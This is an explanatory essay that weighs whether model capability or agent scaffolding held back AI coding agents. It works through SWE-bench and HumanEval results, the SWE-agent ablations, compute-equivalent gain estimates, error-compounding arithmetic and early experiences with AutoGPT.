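# Was model capability or agent tooling the bottleneck for AI software development?

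## What a coding agent is and what GPT-4 could do in 2023

A coding agent is a large language model (an AI system that generates text) running inside a program that lets it read, edit and run code over many steps. Developers give it a bug report or a feature request and get back a finished change. Models were writing code well before they could do this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could turn a short description into a correct short function more often than not. Systems that finish software tasks on their own became common only in 2025 and 2026, and people disagree about what was missing until then.

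Models have improved a lot since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in November 2026 with the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

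The tooling view is that the bottleneck was the program around the model, known as the scaffold or harness, which supplies the model with instructions, tools, memory and retries. The model view is that the models of 2023 were not good enough, whatever program ran them. The joint view is that models and scaffolds improved in response to each other, so nobody can credit them separately.

### One bug fix, step by step

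Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for Python projects, once had a bug that misformatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when the user turned on a certain setting. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) discusses this bug as one of its test cases. The table shows how an agent might fix it. The order of steps is close to the example in *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent. The division of labor follows *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's agent.

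| Step | What the model does | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Takes in the prompt and works out what to look for | Combines the bug report, general instructions and a list of available tools into one prompt, and sends it |
| Search | Asks for a search for "other parameters" | Runs the search and adds the matching file names and lines to the prompt |
| Read the code | Asks to see the most promising file | Opens the file and adds its contents to the prompt |
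| Edit | Writes new lines for the faulty function, which now behaves as if the setting were always on | Saves the new lines to disk and confirms the change |
| Run the tests | Asks for the test command | Runs it and adds the output, which includes a failure in a test with the setting off |
| Revise | Infers from the failure that the function must check the setting first, rewrites it and asks for the tests again | Saves the change, reruns the tests and adds the passing result |
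| Stop | Writes an ordinary message saying the bug is fixed | Sees no further request, ends the loop and shows the message to the user |

Each request in the middle column is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs (for example, the shell tool with a command that prints a file). The model only produces text. The scaffold carries out every action on the computer, but it does not work out what is wrong with Sphinx. The agent loop is the repeated cycle in which the model chooses an action and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model.

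The model also carries nothing over from one step to the next unless the scaffold sends it again. In Codex, the prompt for each call contains the conversation so far, with the latest tool output at the end. All of it has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that a model can take in and produce in a single call. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one task and fill the window, so the scaffold has to manage what goes into it. When the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. This can lose information, at least in Claude Code, where Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be missing from the summary.

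Scaffolds vary widely in how much they leave to the model. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they offered the model between zero and 37 tools. All the agents that let the model act on its own could read, search, edit and execute code. One of the 13, Agentless, sends every task through a fixed sequence of stages with no feedback loop, so its programmers decided in advance much of what the model decides in the table. Another, mini-SWE-agent, is the standard minimal scaffold, with just a plain loop and a command line. SWE-bench uses it to compare models on its leaderboard because such a thin scaffold adds little of its own.

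### Which side training belongs on

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which for GPT-4 included internet data and material that OpenAI licensed. Post-training then adjusts how the model behaves and what it does well.

For GPT-4, post-training meant reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training pushes it toward the answers they prefer. This made the model better at following instructions but seems to have added little raw ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model scored about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Code suits this method well because it either passes its tests or fails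 them, and Newsroom America credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics.

Post-training is counted here as part of the model because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and those changes stay with the model in any scaffold. This choice matters a great deal to the dispute. Suppose two models have identical pretraining, but the second has also practiced fixing bugs in an agent loop, with a reward each time the tests passed. In the same scaffold, the second will probably fix more bugs. That result supports the model view if post-training counts as part of the model, but someone who classed post-training as tooling, because the practice required a scaffold, a test runner and thousands of prepared tasks, could cite the same result for the tooling view.

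The objection is reasonable, and much of the joint view's strength comes from it. Still, drawing the line at the weights separates the two things experimenters can swap, the model and the scaffold. It also makes the tooling view more precise, as the claim that a better scaffold could have got much more out of a model without changing its weights.

### HumanEval: writing a short function

The evidence that GPT-4 could program in 2023 came mostly from tests of short, self-contained problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known test, HumanEval, which has 164 problems written by hand so that models could not have seen the answers in their training data. In each problem, the model gets the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, often with examples, and has to write the rest. The benchmark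 then runs the finished function against an average of 7.7 tests.

One of the easier problems asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. A harder one asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. Codex, Chen and colleagues' 2021 model (not OpenAI's later agent of the same name), had a 90% chance of solving the first in one attempt and a 17% chance of solving the second. It solved 28.8% of the full set. Two years later, GPT-4 solved 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

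With many tries per problem, the weaker Codex did about as well as GPT-4 did with one. Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests, which raised Codex's score to 70.2%. The tests served as an answer key for picking out correct attempts, which no working programmer has, but the result was an early sign that a model's score depends partly on the system around it.

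Code that passed a benchmark's tests could also still be wrong. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests and ran 26 models on it, including GPT-4. Pass rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a function to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The function sorted them and then converted them to a data type that does not keep order, but the original tests did not expose the mistake. GPT-4 also solved a much smaller share of problems as they got harder, even when they stayed short. OpenAI reports that on LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

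### SWE-bench: changing a real codebase

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench because HumanEval problems usually take only a few lines of code to solve, unlike most software work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept the accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped those where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

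For each task, the model or agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The patch is graded on tests that the agent never sees. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the patch solves the problem, and tests that passed both before and after it check whether the patch broke anything else. A task counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

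Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks that costs less to run. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after complaints that some tasks were close to impossible. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions. One task required a warning message with exact wording that appeared nowhere in the issue. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI chose the 500 Verified tasks from the rest, though Verified has since turned out to have flaws too.

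Scores on the three versions can't be compared directly. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of Verified using the same scaffold, Agentless. The score roughly doubled with the same model and scaffold, so the increase doesn't reflect greater ability.

### GPT-4's first result

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only a random quarter of SWE-bench to save money. It resolved 10 of 574 issues (1.74%), even though they gave it the files that the human programmers had changed. When a keyword search picked the files instead, GPT-4 resolved none. Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, resolved 4.8% of the full benchmark when given the right files.

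A model that solved two thirds of HumanEval did this badly on SWE-bench because SWE-bench requires several things that HumanEval doesn't. The model has to find the relevant code, whereas a HumanEval prompt contains everything it needs. The average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the average human fix touches about 33 of those lines, spread over three functions. The model also has to work out the cause of the problem, because a bug report describes what somebody saw go wrong instead of specifying what the code should do, as a HumanEval description does. Finally, its patch has to leave the rest of the program working, which isn't a concern when it writes a new function for HumanEval.

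Giving the model the right files removes most of the searching but leaves the other demands in place, along with the problems of patch format and input length. Given the right files, GPT-4 produced a patch that the computer could apply to the code for only 34% of the tasks. For about one task in six, the files did not fit in its context window of 32,768 tokens.

Jimenez and colleagues then made the task even easier by cutting the files down to the lines that the human fix had changed, plus 15 lines on either side. GPT-4's resolve rate rose to 3.4%, this time on the full benchmark. Better selection of context roughly doubled the same model's score, which is the sort of effect we would expect if tooling were the bottleneck. But GPT-4 still failed on more than 96% of the issues when shown almost exactly where to make the change, which on its face suggests that model capability was the bottleneck.

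The experiment involved no agent loop. Each model produced one patch per issue and could not open another file, run a test or try again. On the Sphinx bug, SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for the benchmark, found the right function but made the mistake in the table above, writing code that behaved as if the setting were always on. A test caught the error, but only during grading, when SWE-Llama could no longer fix it. The 1.74% therefore measures GPT-4 with hardly any scaffold, and is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would have done with a good one. Jimenez and colleagues suggested letting models run their fixes against existing tests before submitting, and in 2024 members of the same Princeton group tried GPT-4 in a loop of that kind, using a scaffold named SWE-agent.

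## The case that tooling was the missing piece

On the tooling view, GPT-4 already had most of the knowledge it needed to fix bugs in 2023 but lacked a way to apply it. A human programmer would also struggle with the Sphinx bug if they had to write the fix in one attempt, without opening the code or running a test. GPT-4 usually worked under much the same conditions, without error messages that might have helped it correct a mistake. On this view, a program that let it open the code, run tests and see the errors would have made GPT-4 far more useful with no retraining.

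Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar argument in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, a March 2024 letter in his newsletter The Batch. He compared the usual way of prompting a model to asking someone to type an essay from start to finish without backspacing. An agent workflow lets the model plan, use tools, criticize its own draft and revise it. Ng expected such workflows to drive massive progress in 2024, "perhaps even more than the next generation of foundation models."

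Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the word "unhobbling" for changes that bring out abilities a model already has. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that GPT-4 had the "raw smarts" for a decent part of many people's jobs. He compared it to a smart new hire five minutes after arriving, who hasn't read the company's documents or code. He wanted developers to give models that background, let them use a computer as a person does, and get them to work for longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, about a few minutes of human thought, while months of human work would correspond to millions of tokens.

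Developers had started letting GPT-4 use a computer well before either of them wrote. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes AutoGPT, an open-source program that was the top trending project on GitHub in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into subtasks, rank them, store them in memory and carry them out. It also gave the model internet access.

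The view still has supporters. Latent.Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) quotes Jerry Liu, who runs the AI company LlamaIndex, as writing that "The Model Harness is Everything" and that the main barrier to getting value from AI is the user's own skill at engineering context and workflows. Liu was talking about what users should do now, so the remark is weak evidence about what held GPT-4 back. He also has a commercial interest, since LlamaIndex sells software that prepares documents for agents. (Latent.Space makes the same point about both sides: people who sell harnesses praise harnesses, and people who sell models praise models.)

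Liu took a more qualified position in a 2026 interview on the podcast *Chain of Thought*. He recalled that models in 2023 had context windows of about 4,000 tokens, far too small for a company's documents, so developers needed extra software to pick out the relevant passages. General agents such as Claude Code now incorporate much of the design work from that period. If an agent can't do a task today, he said, waiting six months will probably work better than over-engineering a solution.

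### Ng's figures from HumanEval

Ng's main evidence was that GPT-3.5 "wrapped in an agent loop" scored up to 95.1% on HumanEval, compared with 48.1% without one and 67.0% for GPT-4. If that comparison is sound, adding the best loop to GPT-3.5 improved the score more than switching to GPT-4 did.

The 95.1% score probably reflects work by GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5. The text of Ng's letter doesn't name the system behind the score, but the same figure appears in *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024), which introduces a debugger called LDB. LDB runs a faulty program on an example test, records the values of its variables after each block of code, and prompts a model to identify the block that went wrong. The paper reached 95.1% by using GPT-3.5 to debug programs that GPT-4 had written with another scaffold, Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023). Of those programs, 91.5% were already correct,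 so debugging with GPT-3.5 added 3.6 percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on programs it had written, and the debugger raised its score from 73.8% to 82.9%. GPT-4 scored 87.2% without a debugger. In this experiment, switching to GPT-4 added 13.4 points and the debugger added 9.1, which reverses Ng's ranking. GPT-3.5's score without the debugger was also much higher than Ng's 48.1%, probably because they used a later version of the model and included example tests in the prompt.

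LATS provides better support for Ng's general claim. This scaffold explores a branching set of candidate programs, runs them against tests and prompts the model to analyze the failures. According to Davidson and colleagues, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval. LATS needed roughly 80 times as much computation per problem as a single answer.

It's not clear that the clever parts of these scaffolds produced the gains. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) reran LDB, LATS and Reflexion and compared them with very simple alternatives. One alternative asked the model again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests in the problem description, making the output a little more random each time. Its accuracy was not significantly different from the best elaborate scaffold's. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more to run than this simple method,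 and LATS cost over 50 times more.

A retry loop is still a scaffold, so this result partly supports the tooling view. It suggests that GPT-4 benefited a lot from being able to check its code against tests and try again, and little from planning and reflection. But HumanEval problems are short and usually come with example tests. On SWE-bench the model doesn't have the grading tests, so it has to work out how to reproduce the bug before retrying helps much. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether more elaborate methods would help there.

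### The SWE-agent experiment

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of tooling by running the same model, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, in three setups on SWE-bench Lite. In the simplest, a keyword search picked files that matched the issue and the model wrote one patch. In the second, the model worked in an agent loop with a plain Linux command line. The third was SWE-agent, an agent loop with commands they had designed for language models.

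| Setup, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Resolve rate | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File retrieval and one patch | 2.67% | 8 | $0.13 |
| Plain shell, no worked example in the prompt | 7.33% | 22 | $0.79 |
| Plain shell with a worked example | 11.00% | 33 | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | 54 | $1.67 |

On the full SWE-bench, the resolve rate rose from 1.31% with retrieval to 12.47% with SWE-agent.

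Yang and colleagues reasoned that command lines and code editors suit people, who can skim past irrelevant text, while a model has to process everything on the screen and can be distracted by the irrelevant parts. They watched the agent work on a separate set of development tasks, noted where it got stuck, and changed the interface to help. They chose the remaining details by testing many combinations of settings.

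The biggest changes were to editing. In a plain shell, the model could either rewrite an entire file or use a text-substitution command that handles multi-line changes badly, and neither method shows the result. SWE-agent has a single edit command that takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text. The scaffold then checks the syntax. If the edit fails, the scaffold discards it, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. If the edit passes, the scaffold immediately shows the model the updated code.

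SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The search commands return a short list of matches or, if there are more than 50, a message requesting a narrower search. To save space in the context window, SWE-agent keeps the five most recent tool outputs in full and cuts each older one to a single line. The prompt also includes a demonstration of the commands.

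Yang and colleagues then ran ablations, in which they changed or removed one part at a time and reran the agent on SWE-bench Lite.

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolve rate | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | – |
| Remove the edit command | 10.3% | 7.7 |
| Keep the edit command but drop the syntax check | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Show search results one at a time | 12.0% | 6.0 |
| Remove the search commands | 15.7% | 2.3 |
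| Show the whole file | 12.7% | 5.3 |
| Show 30 lines of the file | 14.3% | 3.7 |
| Keep the full history | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Remove the demonstration | 16.3% | 1.7 |

An agent using GPT-4 Turbo did worse with a search tool that showed results one at a time, as many text editors made for people do, than with no search tool. It tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or context window. Showing it the whole file also hurt its performance more than showing it too little. Adding tools or information to a scaffold could therefore make the agent worse, and someone had to find out which additions helped.

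The smaller differences may be noise, since 1.7 points is only five tasks. The losses also can't be added up to show how much each part contributed, because the largest losses for the five parts total 23.7 points, more than the 18 that SWE-agent scored. The parts seem to have depended on each other, since without its edit command the agent did slightly worse than the plain shell, even though it still had every other improvement.

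### Having a loop and designing it well

The experiment gives separate evidence for the value of an agent loop and of a carefully designed interface. Moving from retrieval to a plain shell, which gave the model an agent loop, raised the number of solved tasks from 8 to 33. Replacing the shell with the designed interface raised it to 54.

The first gain supports the claim that tests like the original SWE-bench experiment badly understated what GPT-4 could do. It doesn't show that scaffold design mattered much, because a shell in a loop is about the simplest scaffold possible. It also can't by itself explain why useful coding agents became common only in 2025, since AutoGPT had put GPT-4 in a loop by April 2023. The second gain is better evidence that good scaffolds took skill and time to build, which could account for some of the delay.

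The loop was not the only change between the retrieval setup and the shell agent. The shell agent solved 25 more tasks, but 11 of those came only after Yang and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt. It also cost about 11 times as much, so some of the improvement may come from using the model more.

Still, finding the right files probably doesn't explain the gain on its own. SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo, which had to find the lines to change itself. GPT-4 resolved 3.4% when Jimenez and colleagues pointed it to those lines. The two experiments used different versions of GPT-4, but the size of the gap suggests that running code and revising it helped more than knowing where to edit. This fits the agent's behavior, since it usually began by reproducing the bug or searching for its source, and from about the fifth step it mostly alternated between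 editing code and running it.

The design gain came partly from how well the interface suited one model. Yang and colleagues developed SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, then tried it with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Claude scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with file retrieval (4.33% to 2.67%) but lower with SWE-agent (13.0% to 18.0%). Claude's score still tripled, so the interface also helped a model it wasn't built for.

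A good interface wasn't enough for every model, though. Yang and colleagues also tried two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, and found that they performed poorly as agents. Llama 3's context window was only 8,000 tokens, which left little room for a long series of commands and outputs. A model had to reach some minimum level before the loop could help it, which is some evidence that model capability was the bottleneck.

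### How far other scaffolds took GPT-4

GPT-4 scored higher with a scaffold called CodeR than with SWE-agent. In August 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% (8 of 300 tasks) with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% (85 tasks) with the newer CodeR. OpenAI raised this as a problem for safety testing, because a company that tests its model only once may underestimate what the model can do if other people can add a better scaffold after release. It concluded that it should keep testing as scaffolds improve.

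The range comes from a public leaderboard, not a controlled experiment. Different teams submitted the results, and the name GPT-4 covers more than one version of the model. The highest score is the best of many attempts on a benchmark whose tasks are public. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that many agent benchmarks lacked adequate hidden tasks, which made it easy for developers to tune their agents to the test, even by accident. Some of the increase to 28.3% might not have carried over to other software.

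Aschenbrenner cites a similar jump on SWE-bench, where GPT-4 went from about 2% to between 14% and 23% with the scaffolding of Devin, an early commercial coding agent. He says he doesn't know how well Devin works in practice. He also cites results on METR's agent tasks, where GPT-4 scored 5% after pretraining alone and 20% with the post-training it had at release. The score later rose to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding.

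If post-training counts as part of the model, the rise from 5% to 20% is due to the model, and the further rise to 40% combines model and tooling gains that these figures can't separate. Unhobbling in general is a similar mixture. Aschenbrenner's list includes tools and scaffolding, but also human-feedback training, longer context windows and other post-training improvements. He argues that changes to a trained model that take little compute can matter about as much as a much larger training run. That can be true even if most of those changes are to the model's weights.

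### Putting scaffolding in terms of training compute

A jump on one benchmark is hard to compare with a jump on another. Davidson and colleagues tried to solve this by asking how much more computing power developers would have to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute *C* gets a certain score, and a scaffold raises that score. Let *C′* be the compute needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the scaffold. Then:

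compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the compute.

Their figure for coding agents comes from the LATS result on HumanEval. They estimated that OpenAI used about 10 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, although OpenAI has published neither number. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 without it, so the scaffold improved performance more than the estimated tenfold increase in training compute did, at least on short Python functions. LATS reduces the training needed but uses more computation on every problem.

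Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Their survey also covered fine-tuning and better training data, which change the weights, so these figures don't show that scaffolds in general had gains that large. Agents were the only group of scaffolds with a numerical estimate, and there wasn't enough data to give one for two others, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel. Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own and had low confidence in any single figure, though they thought the estimates were informative taken together.

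The measure is also hard to apply to tasks that a model can't do at all without a scaffold. Calculating the gain from SWE-agent would require knowing how large a model has to be to resolve 18% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt with no tools, and nobody in 2023 had trained a model anywhere near that good. Davidson and colleagues declined to give figures for many scaffolds for this reason. The gain on a single benchmark can also overstate a scaffold's value, because extra training tends to improve a model at many things, while a scaffold may help with only one kind of task. They also noted that such techniques often start to work only once a model is large enough.

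### The tasks that scaffolds left unsolved

CodeR scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 with retrieval, but that multiple sounds decisive partly because GPT-4's score was so close to zero. CodeR still left 215 of the 300 tasks unsolved, and those tasks were easier than average. On the full SWE-bench, SWE-agent failed at more than 87% of the tasks.

Yang and colleagues also ran SWE-agent on HumanEvalFix, a benchmark for repairing bugs in short pieces of code. It solved 87.7% of the Python problems, compared with a published score of 47.0% for GPT-4 without the scaffold (an imperfect comparison, since the scores come from different versions of GPT-4). The scaffold was nearly enough for these short problems, but the same model with the same scaffold usually failed in a large codebase.

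Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort SWE-agent's failures on SWE-bench Lite into categories, after checking that its labels matched their own 87% of the time on a sample. In 52.0% of the failures, the agent wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow. Another 23.4% involved a chain of failed edits, which a better editor might have prevented. If a perfect editor had turned every one of those into a success, which is a generous assumption, the resolve rate would have risen from 18% to about 37%.

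Feedback also helped less than the tooling argument implies. In about half of the runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed the syntax check. GPT-4 Turbo usually recovered, but its chance of eventually making a successful edit fell from 90.5% to 57.2% after a single failure, even though the scaffold had shown it the error. Yang and colleagues also doubted that a bigger budget would help much, because successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed runs took 21 on average.

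Someone who holds the tooling view can reply that these were early scaffolds. SWE-agent's score changed by a third depending on how it displayed search results, and CodeR later solved 31 more tasks than SWE-agent did. A scaffold that made the model write better tests might also have caught some of the wrong fixes before the model submitted them. GPT-4's 2024 scores are therefore a lower limit on what it could have done, and they can't show how much higher it could have scored with better tooling.

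Even so, Aschenbrenner didn't expect scaffolding to be enough. He thought an agent able to work like a remote colleague would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, though "possibly not even that much better." He also suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, might teach models to plan and correct their own errors.

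## The case that model capability was the missing piece

On the model view, GPT-4 could write code but lacked other skills that software tasks require, such as choosing a sensible next step, noticing earlier mistakes, and staying on the same task for hours. A scaffold can run the tests and show the model the output, but the model still has to work out why a test failed or whether its approach is wrong. This would explain why GPT-4 Turbo failed to fix most bugs even with SWE-agent's carefully designed tools, and why more than half of those failures were wrong or overly narrow fixes.

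Eric Simons's company, StackBlitz, had spent seven years building a programming environment that runs inside a web browser. In an interview for Latent Space's *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents* (2024), he said the company tried in early 2024 to build a tool that would write whole apps on request. The models weren't accurate enough without a lot of extra software to look up relevant material, and that software caused its own problems. StackBlitz shelved the idea, then revived it after seeing newer models later that year. The resulting product, Bolt.new, passed $8 million in annualized revenue within about two months. This is Simons's account of his own company's success, and StackBlitz also designed a new interface for Bolt, but most of the tooling existed before models were good enough to use it.

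### Reasoning models and thin wrappers

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thinks better models will make most scaffolds unnecessary. He helped create o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company released in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to make that thinking more effective.

In a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that engineers used to build complex systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models could then answer the same questions without a scaffold, and adding one often made their answers worse. He expected the scaffolds being built around reasoning models to be "washed away by scale" too. He accepted that they helped in the short term, but advised developers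 not to spend six months building something they might throw away six months later.

Brown's example concerns scaffolds that made up for weak reasoning. It suggests that a lot of the engineering of 2023 and 2024 was a temporary substitute for a better model. It doesn't show that agents can do without scaffolds, because a reasoning model still needs one to open a file or run a test. Experiments with stronger models can test whether his prediction has held up for later scaffolds.

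Boris Cherny, the lead engineer of Claude Code, made a similar claim about his own product. In Latent Space's interview *Claude Code*, he called it "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model" and said everything special about it came from the model. His team rewrote the program every three or four weeks, and it got simpler over time. For example, they tried several ways of shortening a long conversation to fit the context window, then settled on asking Claude to summarize it. Cat Wu, the product manager, said the model's skill at writing code was the only reason Claude Code was possible.

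Cherny also described a change that supports the tooling view. His first prototype ran Claude in a terminal and did odd jobs such as commenting on the music he was listening to. It became useful to him every day once he let it use the terminal and write code. A thin wrapper can therefore matter a great deal, even if a more elaborate one adds little. Brown and Cherny both work for companies that sell models.

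### How small errors add up

A simple calculation shows why a model could be good at short problems and hopeless at long ones. If a task takes *t* steps, the model has probability *p* of getting each one right, and one mistake ruins the task, then:

chance of finishing = *p*<sup>*t*</sup>

*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) explains the failure of early agents as a result of compounding errors. A model that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time.

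| Success per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps before the chance drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for *t*. For a chance of success *s*, the longest task has about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. When errors are rare, cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies that number of steps by about ten.

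*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can hide a lot of progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% adds only four points on a single-step test, but it lets the model handle tasks five times as long. This could explain why coding agents seemed to become useful quite suddenly, without a matching jump in how well models wrote short functions.

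The calculation doesn't by itself favor the model view, because a scaffold that prevented errors would have the same effect. If SWE-agent's editor had cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, tasks five times as long would also have become feasible. The model view also requires that most of the errors were ones that only a better model could avoid or fix.

### When an agent can catch its mistakes

The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects itself. Neither assumption holds for programming. An agent that writes a faulty line can run the tests, see a failure and restore the old version.

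If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of its steps but catches and undoes four out of five before they do harm, only 1% of its steps leave a lasting mistake. Its chance of finishing 20 steps then rises from 36% to 82%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take and the risk that a repair goes wrong. Learning to catch most mistakes can therefore help as much as a large drop in the error rate.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. GPT-4 Turbo's chance of making a successful edit in SWE-agent fell sharply after one failed attempt. The first failure may not have caused the drop, since hard edits are more likely to fail on every attempt.

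Sinha and colleagues tested the cause directly with a simple task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

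They then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more of a model's past answers were wrong, the worse it did on turn 100. Larger models handled a long, error-free history better, but errors still made them worse. Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This looks like good evidence for the model view, but a scaffold could also help. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt also reduced the problem for models without reasoning, whereas telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve it. Sinha and colleagues didn't test GPT-4, and keeping a running total is much simpler than fixing a bug. They regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

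Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) explains why early models might have been bad at recovering from mistakes. It describes how Stephane Ross trained a neural network around 2009 to play a racing game by copying how he played. Ross usually stayed in the middle of the track, so the training data had few examples of how to get back from the edge. Once the network drifted a little, it was in an unfamiliar situation and made worse mistakes until it drove off the track.

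Ross fixed this by letting the network drive while he supplied the correct steering, which gave it examples of recovery. A language model that has mostly learned to predict human text has a similar gap, because finished documents rarely show someone recovering from the particular mistakes the model makes. People can't correct every mistake a language model might make, but reinforcement learning with automatic feedback lets the model practice recovering from its own. On this account, GPT-4 lacked a skill that developers had to train into the weights.

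### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Toran Bruce Richards posted AutoGPT on GitHub on March 30, 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, built BabyAGI at about the same time, after wondering whether GPT-4 could run a company by itself. Like AutoGPT, it had the model write a list of tasks and work through them.

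Dan Corin was on his third attempt to get something useful out of AutoGPT when he wrote *Auto-GPT* in April 2023 (Corin, 2023). He first asked it to choose investments. It searched the web, found a Forbes article and kept downloading it, even after he suggested that it look for mutual funds. When he restarted it with the same goals, it wrote out a sensible plan but then chose a command called "do_nothing". It did the same when he asked for specific stocks.

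Corin then gave AutoGPT a much easier job, finding a simple, healthy recipe and saving it to a file. It searched the same site several times before recommending Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that didn't work. He concluded that the agent could carry out many activities but couldn't accomplish much.

Others reported similar problems. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital observed in 2023 that GPT-4 could break a job into steps but often got stuck carrying them out, sometimes repeating one step in a loop. Understanding AI cites an early reviewer who found that BabyAGI kept changing the first task on its list instead of moving on to the second. Most people had given up on both programs by the end of 2023.

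McAteer argues that a loop amplifies whatever ability a model already has, and amplifies errors if the model isn't reliable enough. This is a claim about 2023 and not a general defense of the model view, since McAteer thinks later success came from models and scaffolds improving together. The repeated downloads and "do_nothing" commands fit McAteer's explanation well, because the program had offered the model other actions and a person had told it to change course.

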